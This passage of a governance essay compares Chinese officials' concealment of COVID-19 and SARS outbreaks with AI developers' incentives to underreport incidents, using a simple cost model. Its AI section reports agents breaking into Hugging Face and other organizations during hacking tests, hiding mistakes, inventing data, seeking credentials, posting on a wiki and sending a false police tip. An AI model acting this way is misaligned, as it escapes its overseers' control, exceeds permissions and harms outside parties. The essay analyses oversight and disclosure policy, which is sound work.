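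National experts shared the error, or at least did not publicly correct it. The national disease control center did not say clearly that the virus spread between people until January 20, when the physician Zhong Nanshan confirmed it. Shangguan and colleagues point out that a journal article co-written by the center's staff later concluded that such spread had been happening since mid-December. The staff may have worked this out afterward from better data, so the article does not prove that they knew in early January. Even so, the hope of promotion within Hubei cannot explain why scientists in Beijing were slow.

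Shangguan and colleagues also suspect that other provinces hid cases. Thailand found a patient on January 13 and Japan found another on January 16, but no Chinese province outside Hubei reported any until January 19. Far more people travel from Wuhan to the rest of China than to Thailand or Japan. The pattern is odd, but it could have arisen without deception, because hospitals tend to miss a disease they have not been told to look for, as doctors in Inner Mongolia did in March 2003.

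People outside the local hierarchy helped correct its account of the outbreak. Yang credits specialists in Hong Kong and Shenzhen who recognized the risk of human-to-human transmission relatively early, and visiting experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan who asked pointed questions about particular cases in mid-January. The patients in Thailand and Japan were harder to dismiss, because officials in Hubei had no control over how those countries counted cases.

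Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about the disease in a private online group. The police accused him of spreading false information, though the government later honored him as a martyr. The authorities also investigated or punished other clinicians who passed on warnings. These cases gave doctors who heard about them a new reason to keep quiet, regardless of their hospital's evaluation targets.

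On January 20, 2020, the State Council approved adding COVID-19 to the list of notifiable diseases, about three weeks after officials in Wuhan held their New Year's Eve meeting. Until then the new disease had not been on the list, the same gap in the law that officials had cited as an excuse in 2003. On January 23 Wuhan suspended public transport and closed its airport and stations.

### When promotion favored strict control

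After the Wuhan lockdown, China adopted a policy of eliminating every local outbreak, known as zero-Covid, and kept it until December 2022. The Party wanted local leaders to put disease control first, so ambitious officials had reason to do the opposite of what Wuhan's officials had done. *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* (Gong, Yan and Zhao, 2023) tested whether they did.

They combined the biographies of prefecture Party secretaries with a daily record of each prefecture's risk level, which reflected whether zero-Covid restrictions were in force. Like Zeng and Zhou in their study of growth figures, they relied on the age limit of 58 and assumed that leaders approaching it had the strongest promotion incentives.

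Leaders with strong promotion incentives reacted more strongly to new cases and kept restrictions longer. For every additional daily case, averaged over a week, they were 0.727 percent more likely than other leaders to impose zero-Covid measures. If this figure is in percentage points and each extra case adds the same amount, an ambitious secretary whose city averaged ten new cases a day would be about seven points more likely to impose restrictions than one with little hope of promotion. Most of the difference came from relatively large outbreaks.

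The effect was weaker in richer prefectures. Gong and colleagues take this to mean that leaders there were weighing disease control against the damage it would do to the local economy, even though the whole country had orders to put the virus first.

The study strengthens the career explanation by providing evidence that some prefecture leaders changed their behavior in an epidemic in the hope of promotion. Critics of the promotion tournament doubt that this hope changes leaders' behavior much. The study also suggests that whether an ambitious official plays down an outbreak or overreacts to it depends on what superiors are rewarding that year.

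It is much weaker evidence about honesty. Gong and colleagues measured how leaders responded to cases already in the official figures. If an ambitious secretary kept a small outbreak out of those figures, it would not appear in the data. The same secretary might crack down hard on an outbreak too big to hide, and the data would show only the crackdown. The finding that large outbreaks account for most of the effect is consistent with such concealment, but it also has simpler explanations, such as leaders seeing no need for drastic measures over a handful of cases.

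The model suggests that zero-Covid gave local leaders reasons both to report cases and to hide them. A fast-spreading virus raises g, which makes hiding cases less attractive. But when each case counts against the local leader, R, the loss from reporting, also rises, as it did under the SARS pledges of 2003. Giving disease control more weight in officials' evaluations makes them work harder to control disease, but it produces honest reports only if their superiors also treat an early report as a success.

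### Five years to a new law

In February 2020, with Wuhan under lockdown, Xi Jinping called the epidemic a major test of China's system of governance and told officials to fix its weaknesses. He admitted that some places had responded with confusion and contradictory orders. Yang observes that this framing directed attention to laws, laboratories and command structures, and away from the political incentives that had kept bad news from reaching higher officials.

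The health commission published a draft revision of the infectious disease law that October. The State Council did not approve a version until July 2023, after zero-Covid had ended, and the national legislature passed the law on April 30, 2025. Yang thinks the law was delayed mainly because the government's approach to COVID-19 was still changing during the drafting. The leadership was also celebrating its success against the virus, which made it awkward to examine the first weeks in Wuhan.

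Wang Hesheng presented the draft on behalf of the State Council in October 2023 and listed the weaknesses that the epidemic had exposed, including those in monitoring and early warning, treatment, and emergency supplies. He headed the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which the government had unveiled in May 2021 to give disease control more weight in the bureaucracy. The agency had 170 administrative posts and led the professional work of the local disease control centers. Local governments were slow to set up their own bureaus. Hubei, whose capital is Wuhan, did not open one until May 2023.

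The revised law took effect on September 1, 2025. Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) describes faster reporting as one of its aims. A second statute, the Public Health Emergency Response Law, took effect on November 1. It requires hospitals and their staff to report actual or potential emergencies online within two hours, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). Rewards for the first people to report major outbreaks followed in February 2026.

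### What the laws do to the chance of being caught

Most of the changes affect q, the chance that superiors trace a failure to report to the person responsible. Article 45 of the revised infectious disease law requires hospitals to report a new or unexplained disease through the online system within two hours. The 2015 standards already included this requirement, but it is now law. A hospital that fails to report as required faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and, in serious cases, the loss of its license. A hospital that telephoned the local center but did not report online, as happened in Wuhan, would now seem to be breaking the law. The emergency response law allows telephone and fax reports only from institutions without online access.

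The duty to report now applies even before a disease is diagnosed or added to a list. The infectious disease law has a separate category for sudden diseases of unknown cause, and the emergency law covers events that may be about to happen as well as those that have happened. Officials can no longer say, as they did in 2003, that the law did not mention the disease. Army hospitals that treat the public must meet the same reporting deadlines as other hospitals, which closes the gap that helped keep Beijing's SARS count at 37.

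Article 44 goes further by requiring the government to connect hospitals' computers to the disease surveillance system, so that diagnoses and laboratory results flow into it automatically. Lv and colleagues had recommended this in 2021. Where the connection works, the hospital office no longer decides whether to report a case, much as automatic air monitors took the daily pollution reading away from city officials. It works best for diseases that doctors can name and laboratories can test for. In late December 2019, a Wuhan patient's record would have shown a pneumonia of unknown cause, and someone would still have had to notice that there were several such cases.

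Newer rules add other ways to detect such patterns. In December 2025 the disease control administration and the health commission issued measures on infectious disease surveillance, which require each province to get the national administration's approval for its surveillance plan. According to Yang, hospitals must also track how many people visit their fever clinics, and the authorities are to watch online drug sales and public discussion. Under separate instructions from November 2025, provinces are to take tips from the public through hotlines and the messaging service WeChat. A city government would find it hard to suppress information from all these sources at once, though each will also produce many false alarms.

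Under both laws, a local health or disease control department that learns of a possible emergency must inform its own government, the departments one level up and the national departments at the same time. Nobody may interfere with a report. The rule in Wuhan that the city and then the province had to approve each case would clearly violate this.

### What they do to the cost of speaking up

The model treats R as a single number, but a doctor or hospital director who reports a suspected outbreak risks at least two kinds of loss. Someone may punish them for causing alarm if the report is wrong, and local leaders may resent the report if it is right.

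The new laws protect people who report false alarms. Under Article 32 of the emergency response law, a person or institution whose report turns out not to concern a public health emergency bears no legal liability. Article 51 of the infectious disease law has a similar rule. Each creates a narrow safe harbor, meaning a rule that shields people who report from some or all penalties. Neither protects a hospital whose accurate report reveals that it failed to isolate its patients, or an official whose accurate report reveals that he waited three weeks to report.

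The immunity might not have helped Li Wenliang either, because it covers reports, which the law expects people to make to the government, the disease control authorities or a hotline, and Li wrote to his classmates. Both laws still allow fines of up to 1,000 yuan for individuals who deliberately invent or spread false information about an outbreak. The fine should not apply to someone like Li, who had not deliberately invented anything, but the Wuhan police accused him without waiting for proof that he had.

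Rewards also lower R. The infectious disease law provides them for people and institutions that promptly discover and report a new or unexplained disease, and the trial measures of February 2026 make them more concrete for those who report a major outbreak first. Doctors can now gain from reporting, which according to Tong and colleagues they previously could not. The rewards do little for the mayor, because they go to whoever finds the disease and the mayor usually hears of it from somebody else.

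The second kind of loss, the resentment of local leaders, remains. The table below shows why this matters, using invented numbers for a hospital director deciding whether to report an unusual cluster of cases. At the start, the director expects to lose 2 from local leaders' resentment and 0.5 from the risk of punishment for a false alarm.

| Situation | R | g | q | D | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
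|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Hide |
| No liability for false alarms | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Hide |
| The same, plus a reward worth 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | Hide |
| The same, plus automatic data sharing | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Report |
| The same, but local leaders' displeasure costs 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Hide |

Immunity and the reward help, but the director still chooses not to report unless silence also becomes easier to trace. Even all three together can fail if local leaders penalize reporting slightly more. The law forbids leaders to interfere with a report, but they can still pass the director over for promotion a year later without mentioning the report.

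### Penalties and local power

The laws raise D, the penalty for being caught, less than one might expect. Under Article 100 of the infectious disease law, a local government that conceals an outbreak must correct its conduct and receives a public reprimand, and in serious cases the responsible leaders face discipline. A government that fails to organize treatment or control measures faces the same penalties. The emergency law also sets the same penalties for concealment, late warnings and failure to start the emergency response. An official who has already let an outbreak get out of hand therefore gains no leniency by admitting it. The regulations of May 2003 had the same fault. Concealment and failure to respond can each still lead to prosecution if they amount to a crime.

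Article 65 may reduce the harm that follows an honest report. It lets a local government apply the strictest class of control measures to a new or unexplained disease before anyone has identified the cause, as long as it informs the government above it. The higher government can cancel measures it considers inappropriate. The article removes one reason to wait until the science is settled, but it would not have corrected the belief in Wuhan that the danger was confined to a market.

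Local governments keep most of the powers they had in 2019. The emergency law makes the county responsible for emergencies within its borders. If disease control staff think the public needs a warning, they propose one to the health departments, which consult experts and pass the proposal to the local government for a decision. The disease control administration's July 2025 rules on outbreak warnings set out the same procedure. During an outbreak, the local disease control department publishes the case figures, and the national administration takes over only once the disease crosses a provincial border. A city that wanted to withhold news of an outbreak from the public for two weeks would now have more trouble deceiving Beijing, but it would still control the announcement.

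Lv and colleagues had also proposed giving health authorities binding power over disease reporting and over the level of an emergency. The new laws move partway toward this proposal. National officials get reports sooner and lead the professional work of local disease control centers, but local leaders keep their authority over the response. Lv and colleagues doubted that even their full proposal would be enough as long as local leaders could give binding orders and had careers that depended on growth and stability.

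Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better, but mainly in the middle and later stages, once the leadership has decided that the threat is serious. He is less hopeful about the first days, when the evidence is ambiguous and officials still have reason to fear for their careers, avoid blame and keep the public calm.

Under Article 92 of the infectious disease law, if a local government fails in its duties to prevent and control disease, the government above it may summon its leaders for a formal talk. The talk and the corrections that follow must go into the local government's evaluation record. The article does not specify how much this entry should count against a year of strong economic growth. It also does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so a mayor who reports an outbreak on the first day but struggles to contain it could receive the same entry as one who hid an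 outbreak.

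## Whether AI developers have similar reasons to underreport incidents

AI developers also have to decide whether to report incidents that outsiders may never notice. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though some definitions also include near misses. The developer is often the first to know about an incident. Reporting it can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, much as a Chinese official who announced an epidemic could lose credit for growth and public order. But AI executives' careers are not controlled by a Party secretary, and victims, journalists and courts can act without the company's permission. A series of incidents in 2026 showed how OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, behaved under these pressures.

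### What came to light in 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reveals that OpenAI had an early warning. In late May, one of its teams saw AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have. The agents caused an outage on July 4, but the leaders who responded did not know about the messages. They dealt with the faults they could see and let the tests resume, and by July 11 agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

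Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 but did not name OpenAI as the source, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. Staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part about a day later, on July 21. However, the warning from late May had not reached the people who restarted the tests six weeks later.

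On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organizations during security tests, as PBS reported. That announcement came nine days after OpenAI's.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, in another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published a report on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior.

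OpenAI published those rules on September 16, along with six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials nobody had given them and put files on the public internet without asking. Under the rules, OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organizations will generally take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit for them. The deadlines are therefore loosest for cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which another organization is harmed.

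In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had done very little harm. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) adds that a model sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

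According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18 through a public site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model's job was to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

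### Late detection and concealment

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the case is mainly one of late detection. Hoefer reports that the company detected the tip in late September, after about ten weeks, and told the police in early October, less than three weeks later. But the date of detection presumably comes from Anthropic, and outsiders would need the company's records to check it.

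OpenAI's six cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months, which would be since mid-March, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI overlooked at least one case for about five months. If staff instead noticed it at the time, the company kept it from the public for almost a year.

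The wiki episode looks more like concealment from outsiders. OpenAI said that it had not disclosed the episode, which implied that it already knew about the posts. No law clearly required it to tell anyone, but the same was true of officials in Guangdong before the health ministry listed SARS as a notifiable disease.

Incentives can also delay detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out is expensive. Anthropic had to search about 120 million transcripts for each model it found that had reached the open internet. A developer that never searches its records saves that money and will not miss a reporting deadline. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that officials will neglect disease surveillance in the same way.

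### What a report costs the company

In the reporting decision model, hiding trouble is the better choice when g × q × D is less than R, the loss from reporting it. For a developer, R includes the risk that others will use an honest report against it in legal proceedings. Hoefer notes that such a report may state exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors would otherwise have to work hard to establish those facts. Customers may also hesitate to give an AI agent access to their systems after reading about one that misbehaved. A damaging report can also lead to new laws, and American lawmakers have debated stronger controls since the Hugging Face breach.

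For a developer, g is best read as the chance that the problem grows until outsiders notice it, and q as the chance that they then trace it to the company and show that it kept quiet. D is what the company loses if they do. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could pursue a company that conceals known dangers and so misrepresents how safe its systems are. Because this penalty is for deception, D can be larger than R. For an official under China's veto targets, D and R might be equal.

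The table uses invented numbers.

| Situation | R | g | q | D | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves in a contained test | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | Hide |
| A model sends a false form to a stranger's website | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | Hide |
| The same, shortly before a share offering | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 | 3.6 | Report |
| A model breaks into another company | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 7.2 | Report |

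The company reports the break-in, despite the harm to itself being greatest, because the victim is likely to find out anyway. But it hides the contained event, which it could report with very little harm. If developers behaved like this, the public would hear about disasters but little about the smaller failures that came before them.

Bad news before a planned share offering may lower the share price, which raises R. But American securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves important facts out of its offering documents, which raises D. Anthropic filed for an offering in late October 2026, less than three weeks after it disclosed the visa applications and the false tip. The prospect of a sale evidently did not stop the company from disclosing these incidents, though outsiders cannot tell whether it held anything back.

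Some disclosures also harm a developer less than others. WDBO describes a long report, published while Anthropic was planning its offering, on how spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups had misused Claude. A developer that reports misuse can blame the user, as Vietnam and Singapore could say that SARS had come from abroad. The October report tested Anthropic's candor more, because its own models had acted without a user who could be blamed.

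The model fits OpenAI's six disclosures poorly. Several concerned behavior inside the company's own training systems, which outsiders were unlikely to discover. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped the disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations. A company that helps write the rules may get rules it finds acceptable, and a reputation for candor may win it customers or recruits. For such a company, R could be close to zero or even negative. But OpenAI also published the six cases 12 days after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode, when it had reason to think that more would become public.

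### What a report costs an employee

An engineer who notices something odd makes a similar decision before the company does. Reporting it may delay a product or irritate a manager whose schedule depends on the test, and employees who own shares lose money if bad news lowers the company's value. Saying nothing is usually safe. Suppose the oddity has a 10 percent chance of becoming serious, someone would then have a 20 percent chance of tracing the silence to the engineer, and the engineer would lose 5 units if that happened. The expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.1 units, so even mild embarrassment about raising a false alarm could prevent a report.

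The early warning at OpenAI shows that information can fail to reach the people in charge at a developer, but not that anyone was afraid to pass it on. OpenAI says that its response leaders were unaware of the agents' message exchange and that people did not yet understand its wider implications. The team that saw the first signs may have thought they were a minor fault, just as doctors in several Chinese provinces mistook SARS for ordinary pneumonia. When OpenAI published its account, it was still reviewing how its working practices had affected the response. To establish that the team distorted what it reported to its superiors, investigators would need to know what it wrote down, whom it told and what it expected to happen next.

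OpenAI's September rules make internal reporting easier. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. If colleagues overrule an employee who wants the company to disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leaders. This lets an engineer bypass a reluctant manager, but the final appeal is still heard by someone who works for the company.

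Reporting a problem outside the company is riskier for employees than reporting it internally. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties, such as leaks to the media. Developers have good reasons for such a rule, since a leak could reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw. But it puts employees in a position somewhat like that of health officials in Guangdong, who could tell the ministry about SARS but could not warn a neighboring province. The usual penalty for an employee is dismissal, whereas Chinese doctors risked prosecution.

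### What the laws require

Merken and Scarcella found no general American law that makes developers disclose dangerous behavior before it has caused concrete harm, although in October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Every state requires companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data. Two states and the European Union have also passed laws that cover AI incidents directly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws' definitions and supplies most of the table.

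| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or by loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
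| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither a false police tip nor 20 unfinished visa applications comes close to that threshold.

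GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, reports that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach to be below the threshold also. Nobody was killed or hurt, so only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied. That clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but the exclusion may not have covered OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking skills. Someone would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether they had "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, usually makes that judgment first.

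The gap resembles the one in China's 1989 disease law. In Fortune (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the American transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki episode. Chinese officials used the gap in their law as an excuse for silence, but OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California did not require it. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. The breach was more likely to qualify under European law, which counts serious harm to property, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition also leaves out near misses.

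California's penalties are small for the companies they cover. Merken and Scarcella report that SB 53 applies its transparency rules to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The largest fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue. A developer that weighed only the fine would have little reason to report an incident that might lose it a large contract. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from lawsuits, federal investigators and a loss of trust.

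### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on an American stock exchange must regularly tell investors about important risks and events in public filings. In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether AI incidents appear in these filings. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after it.

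| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose car had injured someone might have warned investors about the safety of its products without mentioning automated driving.

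The searches probably did not miss much. Chincholikar and Chawla picked 40 of the incidents for which they had found no specific disclosure, read every relevant filing in full and found nothing the searches had missed. They also changed the search period and removed the companies with the most incidents, and the share of incidents without specific disclosure stayed between 92.5 and 99 percent.

The companies did not necessarily break any rule. They must tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of these incidents were minor for businesses as large as Alphabet and Meta, which together accounted for 167 of the 307. The incidents that did appear in filings tended to have legal consequences or large financial effects, including about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business.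 More serious harm did not clearly lead to more disclosure. Companies gave specific information about two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones. But with only seven disclosures in total, the test had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

The study is weak evidence of concealment. Its database collects media reports, so every incident the companies left out of their filings was already public. An incident that a company had hidden from the media would not be in the sample. Chincholikar and Chawla also had to exclude 243 incidents involving private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic. The study does show that filings for investors can't replace an incident reporting system, because companies mostly use them to report events that affect their finances.

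A share offering would only partly change this. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A serious break-in might meet that test, but a model deceiving its developer during training probably would not.

### Who can expose a company

The 2026 incidents differ most from SARS in how the public learned of them. GovAI lists the sources as independent researchers, the developers themselves, companies that the agents had breached and government evaluators. In Guangdong the propaganda bureau could stop newspapers from covering the epidemic, and Hong Kong's health department could not get an answer to a fax. OpenAI could not have stopped Hugging Face from announcing the break-in or the researchers from publishing what they found on the wiki. The Philadelphia police also criticized Anthropic in public, which a Wuhan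 hospital could not safely have done to the city government.

AI executives who hide an incident also have to consider that a victim may sue and a judge may order them to hand over the company's internal messages. A Chinese county leader in 2003 had little reason to fear a lawsuit from a patient. However, the risk of lawsuits also discourages candid writing inside AI companies, since engineers who expect lawyers to read their messages may avoid putting concerns in them.

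Rivals have been less useful in exposing incidents. They could gain customers by doing so, but they are missing from GovAI's list. A rival may not know about a competitor's incident, and may have had similar ones itself. Anthropic's July disclosure closely followed OpenAI's, so one developer's admission may encourage others to disclose their own incidents, since they would look less exceptional. Daily case counts from every province may have had the same effect in China after April 2003.

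Competition can also discourage reporting, because a developer that reports more incidents than its rivals may look less safe. Requiring all developers to report would reduce this disadvantage, but a company can sincerely want such a rule and still report less than it would require. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress to require developers to give prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed.

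Outside checks work only when someone outside can see the problem. Even Hugging Face, which knew that someone had broken into its systems, did not name OpenAI in its announcement. The public learned the source because OpenAI found it in its own records and disclosed it. Someone who receives a false tip or a strange visa application may not know that an AI model sent it. If a model misbehaves entirely within a training run, there is no victim to complain. In these cases outsiders depend on the developer's honesty almost as much as the health ministry depended on provincial figures.

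### Remedies

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would include most of the events of 2026 and let investigators learn from a failure before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues say that mature high-risk industries systematically track near misses, but that no such system is widely used for AI.

Near misses are hard to define, however. One of OpenAI's six cases involved 27 notes in which a model had left itself improper instructions. Regulators would have to decide whether this was one event or 27, and whether each of the many small failures in a training run also counts. A rule that is too broad would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and one that leaves too much to the developer's judgment would repeat the problem with SB 53.

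A legal duty also does little if nobody can detect a violation. In the decision model, R was 1 for the contained event, and the expected loss from hiding it was only 0.3. Doubling q, the chance that outsiders discover the company's silence, raises that loss to 0.6, which is still below R. A safe harbor for prompt, honest reports might halve R to 0.5, but that would also be insufficient by itself. With both changes, the expected loss exceeds R and the company reports. For the false form on a stranger's website, either change alone would be enough.

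The best-known safe harbor is in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks before, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

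NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe and useful to them.

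There is weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved. The reports cannot show how many mistakes people leave out. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields showing that the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on people's incentives to report and on whether they could do so confidentially or without punishment. A rise in reports after a reform may therefore reflect greater honesty, and a regulator that punished the rise would undo the benefit.

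Confidential reporting would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without a name seldom identifies anyone. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the details of an unusual incident could easily reveal which one was responsible. Pilots also mainly fear the regulator, which can promise leniency, whereas developers may worry more about customers and private lawsuits, which a regulator cannot control. Confidential reporting may therefore suit individual engineers better than their employers.

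Protecting companies from lawsuits would also be unfair to people their models had harmed. Aviation law has a partial solution. American accident investigators publish their findings, but lawyers suing for damages cannot use the investigators' report as evidence and have to establish the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk companies take by reporting incidents, while keeping them liable for harm. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which seems sensible because a badly designed one could let a company escape punishment simply by reporting first.

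Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national AI incident database like those that track aviation incidents and medical device failures. The database would help researchers see patterns across companies. But a national database works only if people have a reason to report to it. China's direct reporting system was also a national database, and hospitals in Wuhan left their first COVID-19 cases out of it.

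Independent investigation would make underreporting easier to detect. After the Hugging Face breach, two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the models' behavior, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. This was much more outside scrutiny than Guangdong's leaders accepted in 2003. But GovAI thinks the limited scope of these voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered, and a company that invites investigators can usually decide what they see. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses, and specifying the records developers must keep.

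China's experience with false growth figures supports giving investigators real powers, since the survey teams Nian studied made a visible difference only once they could report leaders for punishment. Investigators also need developers to keep records. Researchers could rebuild the wiki's deleted pages because the site kept an edit history, but nobody outside a developer can reconstruct a training log after the company has erased it.

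Whistleblower protection lowers an employee's R and raises the company's q, because dozens of people may know about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so reports from staff would still be valuable even if monitoring improved. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

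That protection has the same high threshold as the rest of the law. An engineer who wanted to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip could not easily call it a danger from a catastrophic risk. People who are leaving have less to lose by speaking out. The Next Web reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety. Jiang Yanyong and Gao Yaojie had also retired before they spoke out. A reporting system that relies on people who have left will miss much of what current staff know.

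## Whether governments would pass on reports of AI incidents

Officials who receive a company's report of an AI incident may still fail to pass it on. Guangdong's doctors told their superiors about SARS in early January 2003, but officials told the public nothing until February 10. Whether officials today would pass on bad news about AI depends on who controls their careers and whether an AI failure would count against them.

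Whether officials pass on a report also depends on whose system failed. An official who receives a developer's report can usually blame the developer, much as Vietnam and Singapore could say that SARS had come from abroad. If the system belongs to the official's own agency, passing on the report partly means admitting the agency's own failure. An agency that tested a company's model before release and raised no objection may share the blame with the company.

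In the reporting decision model, R is now what the official loses by passing the news on, and D is what the official loses if someone later finds out that the official withheld it. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation | R | g | q | D | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency with no stake receives a developer's report | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 2.1 | Pass it on |
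| The same, but superiors prefer silence | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.6 | Hide |
| The agency had tested the model before release | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 2.1 | Hide |
| The agency's own system fails | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | Hide |
| The same, but the supplier must also tell an outside office | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 | Pass it on |

When a developer reports an incident, the company has a dated copy of the report, so an official who ignores it is fairly easy to catch. When an agency's own system fails, there may be no such copy. Superiors who prefer silence make reporting riskier for officials and are unlikely to punish anyone for keeping quiet.

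### Chinese targets and reporting rules

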